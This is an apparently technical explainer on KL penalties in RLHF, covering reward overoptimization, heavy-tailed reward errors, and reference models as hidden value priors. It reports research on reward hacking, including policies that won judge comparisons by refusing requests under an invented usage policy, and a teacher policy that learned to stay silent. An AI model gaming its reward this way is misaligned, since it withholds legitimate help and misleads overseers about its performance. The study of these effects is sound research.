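Two methods near the frontier can still differ greatly. The table compares best-of-100 with the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence, for normally distributed rewards. Mroueh gives the formulas for other divergences of best-of-N.

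| | Best-of-100 | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), nats | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Gain, in standard deviations | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| KL(π_ref‖π), nats | 94 | 3.6 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 1,380 |
| A response of median reward becomes | $6\times10^{27}$ times less likely | 37 times less likely |
| A response 4 standard deviations above the mean becomes | 100 times more likely | 1,260 times more likely |

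Best-of-N almost eliminates mediocre responses, but it can't make any response more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. The tilted distribution keeps some mediocre responses and has no such limit on how much it can boost the highest-scoring ones. The two are nearly indistinguishable on a reward-KL plot, but they could behave quite differently if the highest-scoring responses are the ones the reward model scores incorrectly.

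## When the reward is wrong: what the anchor protects against

The main practical argument for anchoring is that the reward model can be wrong. Reward models learn from comparisons between particular responses, so their scores should be fairly accurate for similar responses but may be badly wrong for unfamiliar ones. A policy that maximizes the score tends to produce the responses with the most inflated scores. Maximizing the score alone is therefore the wrong goal even for someone who cares only about reward, because the score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *gold reward*, the standard people actually care about.

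In the three-response example, suppose A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A and B deserve their scores, but C exploits a flaw in the reward model and has a gold reward of 0.

| β | KL, nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 4.22 | 2.94 | 0.12 |
| → 0 | 4.61 | 3.00 | 0 |

As β falls, the gold reward rises a little, peaks near β = 0.8, and then drops below its starting value while the proxy reward keeps climbing. The penalty protects the policy from this drop, but it doesn't correct the proxy. At the peak, the policy is 0.21 nats from the reference model and earns a gold reward of 1.14, whereas a correct reward would have brought it to 1.32 at the same divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes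 this objection in general terms, arguing that a policy trained within a smaller KL limit is still maximizing a flawed proxy.

### How β amplifies errors

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the proxy as the gold reward $r^*$ plus an error $e$. The tilted distribution for the proxy is then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

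which is the policy one would want, tilted a second time by the error. Overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored one by $e^{1/\beta}$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as β falls, and that this explains why weak penalties lead to reward hacking.

The odds grow exponentially, but the loss in gold reward levels off because it can't exceed the range of the gold reward. In the example, training on the proxy instead of the gold reward lowers the gold reward by 0.07 points at β = 1, 0.37 at β = 0.5 and 1.82 at β = 0.2, out of a possible 2.

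### Measured overoptimization

Measuring gold reward with people is expensive, because every new policy needs new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

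The gold reward rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward well:

$$\text{best-of-N: } d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both differ between the two methods. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under the second, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

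Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit is less impressive. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting point because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold reward held up longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach its peak and to fall from it, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

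### A penalty or an early stop?

Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty at several values of β, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, which the researchers describe as "akin to early stopping".

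The idealized update from the previous section shows how this can happen. If each step multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, then after $k$ steps without any penalty the policy is

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\eta\, r(y)}$$

which is the tilted distribution for $\beta=1/(k\eta)$. Stopping after $k$ steps therefore gives exactly the policy that penalized training with that β would converge to, and training for longer is the same as lowering β. If the gold reward peaks along this path, one can stop there by watching the clock or by choosing the right penalty.

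Real PPO doesn't follow this path exactly, since the penalized runs got more proxy reward per nat. But the extra reward seems to have been error in the proxy. This is possible because the policies with the most proxy reward at a given divergence aren't the ones with the most gold reward.

Gao and colleagues warn that this null result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The runs without a penalty were also already somewhat restrained, because PPO limits how much the policy can change in each update, which slows its drift from the reference model.

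However, a newer experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, supports the same conclusion. They used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Policies trained against judges that didn't reason before scoring showed the familiar pattern of rising proxy scores and eventually falling gold scores. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve performance, so they left it out by default.

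Policies trained against judges that did reason first earned very high gold scores by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy that banned it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. With this trick, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by a different model. Experiments that use a model as the gold standard can therefore miss some overoptimization.

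If a penalty works like early stopping, it also requires someone to know where to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true reward may start to fall before the proxy levels off, so a stopping rule needs independent evidence of quality. Choosing β needs the same evidence. When such evidence exists, stopping can work better than penalizing. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early stopping guided by a detector of reward hacking produced a Llama 2 7B model that GPT-4 preferred more often than one trained with a KL penalty.

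A KL penalty can even preserve hacking. Suppose a flawed checker gives a reward of 1 to both correct answers and one kind of hack. The log-odds rule implies that the anchored optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of these hacks to correct answers at every β. This helps if training without the penalty would drift toward the hacks, but hurts if it would drift away from them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) includes a case where the penalty hurt, with accuracy falling from 97.8% to 82.1% when β was raised to 0.3.

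### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. They had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula.

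With a weak anchor, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. More training increased the divergence and lowered the win rate. IPO was less prone to this, as expected from a loss that stops each log-ratio at a fixed value, and the largest IPO model showed almost no decline.

Among models of the same size, how well the implicit reward predicted the preference labels during training was not clearly related to how good the model's summaries were. A developer who watches only the loss could therefore easily train past the point where summary quality peaks.

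### How much divergence the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be accurate over a wider range of responses, so a policy should be able to move further before its gold reward peaks. Aouad and colleagues calculate how much further in a simple model. Gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses suitable. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$ nats, the gain in gold reward is at most

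$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root bound from the previous section. The other part comes from counting the responses in the data. There are at most $2M$ of them in $M$ comparisons, and the data give no information about any others, whose expected reward is the average. A policy can at most pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ suitable responses that appear in the data, and the largest of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also show how to come within a constant factor of the bound, by comparing every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses.

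Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. They advise letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. A smaller $K$ wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The test of the law used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest gold reward reached with each proxy under best-of-N, with up to 8,192 samples, and under the tilted distribution, which was approximated by reweighting samples. When the labels always favored the response with the higher gold reward, a curve of the form $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation. When about a third of the labels were reversed, it explained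 95% to 96%.

These results support logarithmic growth more firmly than the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the square root, and plain $\log M$ did slightly better with noisy labels. The experiments also didn't include trained policies. Since nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, practitioners can use the advice to decide how fast to raise the KL limit as data grows, but not where to set it.

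The theory predicts that gold reward levels off rather than falls. In the proof, the proxy is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy harder never lowers expected gold reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model that gives some responses high scores that the data don't justify.

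### Light and heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty can limit such errors depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error.

The favorable case is an error that is independent of utility and has *light tails*, which means that the probability of an error above $t$ falls at least as fast as some exponential $e^{-ct}$. Since $e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, tilting acts on $V$ and $X$ separately, and the policy's utility is distributed exactly as it would be with a perfect reward at the same β. The error only wastes KL divergence. If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$, then

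$$\text{utility gain}=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}{2\beta^2}$$

When the error varies as much as the utility, the policy needs twice the divergence for the same gain, or gets 71% of the gain for the same divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then utility grows without limit as β falls, so a looser penalty is always better.

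With *heavy tails*, extreme errors are more common than under any exponential distribution, and the penalty can fail completely. Suppose a policy copies the reference model, except that it moves a little probability onto responses with an error above $t$. To raise the average proxy reward by at least 10, it needs to give those responses a total probability of about $10/t$. The last three columns give the KL divergence for different tails.

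| Error threshold t | Probability moved | Heavy tail, 1/t³ | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats | 50,000 nats |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time, so its average utility barely changes if utility has light tails. Yet its proxy reward is at least 10 points higher, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats under the heavy tail. Moving less probability to even more extreme errors lowers the divergence further, and the proxy reward a policy can gain this way has no limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

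The formula for the tilted distribution also fails. If $U$ has a heavy upper tail, the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ is infinite for every β, so $Z$ is infinite and the anchored objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are only one family among many with high scores, and that training may not find them. Capping the reward removes the problem, because a bounded error can't have heavy tails. They caution that a cap can misstate the goal when true value is itself heavy-tailed, as with trading profits.

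### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tail of scores from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 closely followed a normal curve in two examples of 5,000 samples each.

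This evidence is reassuring but thin. It concerns the scores rather than the errors, and 5,000 samples are too few to tell us about responses that occur once in a million. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of tail shape easily produce false positives in evaluations of language models. Tests can also be falsely reassuring. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-N with known errors and up to 512 samples. When the errors had clearly heavy tails, true quality started to fall before N reached 512. With a milder heavy tail, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually fall.

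If reward models have light tails, something other than heavy tails must explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues show that independent normal noise would only slow the rise in gold reward, and they attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility depend on each other.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which such dependence is enough. Utility follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of utility, and every tail is light. But responses with a proxy score above 1 have an average utility of 0.74, while those with a score above 3 average only 0.34, because nearly all of the higher-scoring group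 are mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues write that the average falls to zero as the threshold keeps rising. It actually starts to rise again and approaches 1, but can't go higher. Real reward models show a similar pattern on math problems. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), incorrect answers had lower average scores than correct ones, but their scores often varied more.

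### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces assumptions about tails with an assumption about correlation. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and they say hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy.

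Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error that has unit variance and no correlation with the true reward. No policy can raise the average of such an error by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, meaning its coverage coefficient minus 1. Rearranging gives their theorem:

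$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

KL divergence can't serve the same purpose without an assumption about tails. In the heavy-tailed column above, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 10,000 to a million. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this happens because chi-squared penalizes the probability ratio itself, the property that χPO also relies on.

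The bound also separates best-of-100 from the tilted distribution at 3.6 nats, whose chi-squared divergences were 49 and 1,380 in the earlier comparison with normally distributed rewards. Best-of-100 is certain to improve the true reward if the proxy's correlation with it exceeds 0.93. The tilted distribution needs a correlation above 0.997. (Either may improve the true reward at lower correlations, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.)

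The RLHF experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one to supply the true reward. The table gives the median over five runs at the best penalty weight.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty it was. The difference between the two penalties' results is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent. The large drop without a penalty doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' null result, because this experiment didn't test stopping the unpenalized run at its peak.

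Outside RLHF, it mattered more whether the penalty applied to individual actions or to the situations and actions that the policy reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy can stay close to the reference policy in every dose and still bring the patient's glucose to levels that the reference policy never produces. Penalizing divergence in individual actions gave a slightly worse result than the reference policy, while penalizing divergence in the situations and actions reached removed about a third of the shortfall. Both results held for either kind of divergence. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

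### Reducing the error itself

Other methods aim to make the reward more accurate where the policy uses it. A common one is an *ensemble*, which averages the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the anchored optimum under this average with the anchored optimum under the gold reward. They prove that the gap in gold reward between the two is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound. The constant depends on β, so a small β may require a very large ensemble.

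The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that errors cancel out on average across reward models. If every model learned from raters who favor long answers, they will all overrate long answers, and averaging them won't remove that bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list systematic bias as a limitation, and it is a serious one because models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors.

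In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead steer training toward regions where they expect the reward to be accurate. They argue that hacks often occur where a small change in the response changes the score a lot, so they penalize the size of the policy's gradient. This worked better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a learned reward model, rule-based math grading or a language model judge. Their theory assumes continuous actions instead of text, and they note that it doesn't rule out regions where the reward is flat but wrong.

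### Staying close to an imitator

All these arguments depend on the reference model itself behaving acceptably. In practice it is a network that imitates people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 1%. A policy that copies the imitator then has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

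Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave and more weight to simpler ones. One such hypothesis is that people act normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever maximizes the reward. Until the event occurs, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the hypothesis that people always act normally. Its weight is lower only because it takes longer to describe. If its description is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives this hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight of the normal one.

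A policy that behaves this way after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats, however long the behavior lasts. More training data hardly helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring. This is worrying if the reward is flawed enough that near-maximal reward requires harmful behavior.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice, using the language model Mixtral 8x7B as both the reference model and a simulated student. They trained a policy to act as the student's teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive, and capped the total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of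 0.5, apparently more than conversation earned.

Most of the divergence came at the start. Once a conversation contained a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added little further divergence. In longer conversations with the same cap on total divergence, empty turns were at least as frequent as in shorter ones, even though the divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the reference model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

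The experiment supports one part of the argument, that a policy can use a modest amount of divergence to switch an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that near-maximal reward is simple to pursue. The silent teacher the experiment produced is also far from being a dangerous agent, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can compute.

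One proposed remedy is to use a *pessimistic* imitator as the reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and assigns the leftover probability to asking a person for help. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes the people being imitated, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator well for language models. Even a perfect one would sometimes have to ask for help, and it could keep a capable system from using good strategies that no person would have tried.

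## The reference model as a hidden prior over values

A reference model can behave acceptably and still lean toward some values over others. The anchored objective carries those leanings into the trained policy, even if the reward is exactly right. Splitting the logarithm in the KL penalty shows how:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]+\beta H(\pi)$$

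Here $H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y)]$ is the policy's entropy. The reference model appears only in the middle term, which works like a reward. Anchored training on $r(y)$ is the same problem as training on $r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ with an entropy bonus, so for a given $r(y)$, a response scores higher the more likely it is under the reference model.

The objection is that nobody chose this credit as a judgment of value. Practitioners pick β by results, and they usually take the SFT model as the reference because training starts from it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) discusses the choice of reference in terms of stability, adaptability and memory use. Yet β and the reference model determine how strongly people must prefer a response before the trained model gives it more often than one the reference model favors.

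### The exchange rate

If the reference model makes one response ten times as likely as another, the less likely response needs $\beta\log 10\approx2.3\beta$ more reward for the two to be equally likely after training. The Bradley-Terry model converts this reward gap into the share of raters who would have to prefer the less likely response.

| β | Reward value of a tenfold advantage | Raters needed to offset it |
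|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 50.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 50.06% |

The rate also depends on how consistently raters choose. If they became half as consistent, every fitted reward gap would halve, and the reference model would count for twice as much relative to what the raters value.

The entropy term limits how far the objection goes. Without it, a policy choosing between equally rewarded responses would always give the one the reference model makes most likely. With it, equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds, so the anchor preserves the reference model's leanings and doesn't amplify them. (Decoding can still amplify them. If a model gives one of two one-word answers 70% of the time, always picking the most probable word turns 70% into 100%.)

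### Meanings and wordings

People usually care about what a response means, and a meaning can have a huge number of wordings. Suppose the reward depends only on the meaning $m$. Summing the tilted distribution over all the wordings of $m$ gives

$$\pi^*(m)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta},\qquad \pi_{\text{ref}}(m)=\sum_{y\text{ means }m}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

So the prior that matters is the reference model's total probability for a meaning. Within each meaning, the wordings keep their reference proportions.

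Comparing the probabilities of individual responses can be misleading about which advice the trained policy will give more often. Suppose someone asks about a mild fever. The reference model recommends seeing a doctor 2% of the time, always in the same sentence. It recommends resting at home 10% of the time, spread evenly across 10,000 wordings, so each has a probability of 0.001%. The sentence about seeing a doctor is 2,000 times as likely as any single wording of the other advice, but if both kinds of advice earn the same reward, the trained policy will recommend rest five times as often.

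In their paper on preference collapse, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One was usually overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences between them were much more even. They suspect that length explains part of this gap, and it could easily explain most of it. Any single long response is very improbable, but there are far more possible long responses than short ones, so the reference model may still write long ones most of the time. Extreme odds between two responses are therefore weak evidence of how often the model expresses the view in either one.

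Rewards in practice also depend on wording. The factor $e^{r(m)/\beta}$ then becomes the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's wordings of $m$, and high scores dominate that average. Suppose two opinions have the same average reward, but only one opinion's scores vary with wording, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, that opinion gets the same boost as it would from 1.25 extra points of reward, which is over five times the boost from being ten times as likely under the reference model. A reward for style can therefore shift which opinions a policy expresses, even when raters don't favor either opinion.

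### When log-probability reflects values

Even a high total probability for a meaning doesn't amount to endorsement. A model may give an answer often because it is true, because it is a cliché, or because many people argued about it in the training text.

Two comparisons help isolate something closer to a value. The first compares two models on the same answers, which cancels much of the effect of word frequency and length because both models learned from similar language. The second compares one model's answers to a question and its opposite. If the model ranks "freedom" highly only because the word is common, it should also rank "freedom" highly as an answer to "What is the worst thing ever?"

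Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used both comparisons in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, though mainly to study reward models. They used ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models, to score single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world or something similar, and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad dimensions of value. *Agency* covers individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and *communion* covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

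On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, so word frequency can't be the whole explanation. The effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) were 0.40 to 0.43, small to medium by convention. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. On average, a Llama-based model's ten highest-scoring words included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and none for a Gemma-based model.

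Christian and colleagues found the same split, with the same reversal, in the log-probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to 82 of the nouns. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They also applied the identity behind DPO to pairs of language models. Since a model $\pi_2$ is the anchored optimum for reference model $\pi_1$ under the reward $\beta\log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$, they could treat the difference between two models as a reward. For the question about the greatest thing ever, they weighted these log-ratios by the models' average probability for each word, to filter out words that both models were unlikely to produce. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma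 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

By the same formula, replacing a Gemma reference model with a Llama one, and changing nothing else, has exactly the same effect as adding $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{Llama}}/\pi_{\text{Gemma}})$ to the reward.

### Inheritance through the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and fitting it to comparisons changes only part of what that copy has learned. The leanings that Christian and colleagues found in reward models come from this starting model, not from a KL penalty. They tested this by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models' leanings narrowed early, stabilized about a third of the way through training, and never closed.

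Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data shrank the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. That amount wasn't enough for reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, which favored communion even more than Gemma-based ones and still differed from the others. A large gap also remained in other developers' Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although those developers used a training method that deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities. Christian and colleagues' own runs used low-rank adaptation, which restricts how the weights can change, so full training might need less data. They also note that their tests cover mostly one-word answers.

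Pretrained values can therefore reach the policy through the reward model, even without a KL penalty. Christian and colleagues conclude that work on KL regularization "addresses only half the problem". Lowering β reduces the reference model's influence relative to the reward, but it also magnifies errors in the reward, including inherited ones. Christian and colleagues mostly report ranks instead of reward differences, so it isn't clear how large the inherited errors are in practice. If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same base model, that model's leanings affect the policy through both, usually in the same direction.

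### Which stage of training sets a model's values?

The anchor matters in practice only if the reference model already has distinct values and later training leaves them mostly in place. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Value Drifts*. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic, so differently worded answers could count as the same stance.

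Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The datasets leaned the same way, with about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive.

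Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets then caused "minimal to no value drift". This slightly overstates their results, since support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, which has no reference model. But most shifts were smaller, which they explain well by showing that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets rarely differ in stance. When the reward gap between two stances is close to zero, the log-odds rule implies that the policy keeps the reference model's odds at any β. The hidden prior is therefore strongest on questions where raters were rarely given a choice between stances.

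To test labels that do concern values, Bhatia and colleagues generated 9,453 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. On immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points when the labels favored support, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when they favored opposition. SimPO raised support by 15 points when the labels favored it. PPO left support unchanged when the labels favored it and lowered it by 2 points when they favored opposition. The researchers attribute the PPO result to the KL penalty.

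The penalty alone probably can't explain a shift of zero. If the reward model had learned that one stance wins 90% of the time, the anchored optimum would multiply that stance's odds by nine even at $\beta=1$. The lack of a shift suggests that the reward model's scores barely depended on the stance, or that training stopped far short of its optimum. The better evidence for the anchor is a test that varied $\beta$ in PPO, where a large $\beta$ kept the stances near those of the reference model and a smaller one allowed more drift. The paper reports the opposite pattern for DPO, with smaller values of $\beta$ keeping the model closer. That conflicts with DPO's optimum, and may reflect how far each run got in training more than its target.

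Other studies also find that early stages of training have lasting effects, but they don't isolate the penalty:

- Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with DPO and PPO. They then estimated how the models weigh honesty against kindness when, say, a friend asks about a bad cake. Qwen put more weight on being informative in every combination, and the choice of dataset didn't make the two models converge. All the PPO runs shared one reward model, which rules out differences in reward-model initialization there. But each model was both the starting point and the reference, so either could explain the result.
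- Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two pretrained models and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed. The resulting models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. There was no KL penalty in these runs, so pretrained traits can persist just because training starts from them.
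- Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They behaved remarkably alike on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat on a coding task. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini, and the comparison can't tell whether an anchor preserved these traits or the later rewards simply didn't bear on them.

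### Changing only the reference model

The cleanest test would keep the starting weights and the reward fixed and change only the reference model in the KL penalty. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) came close to this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, where they trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on the same 64,000 comparisons, using three different reference models. The table gives each combination's best length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score across several values of β.

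| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
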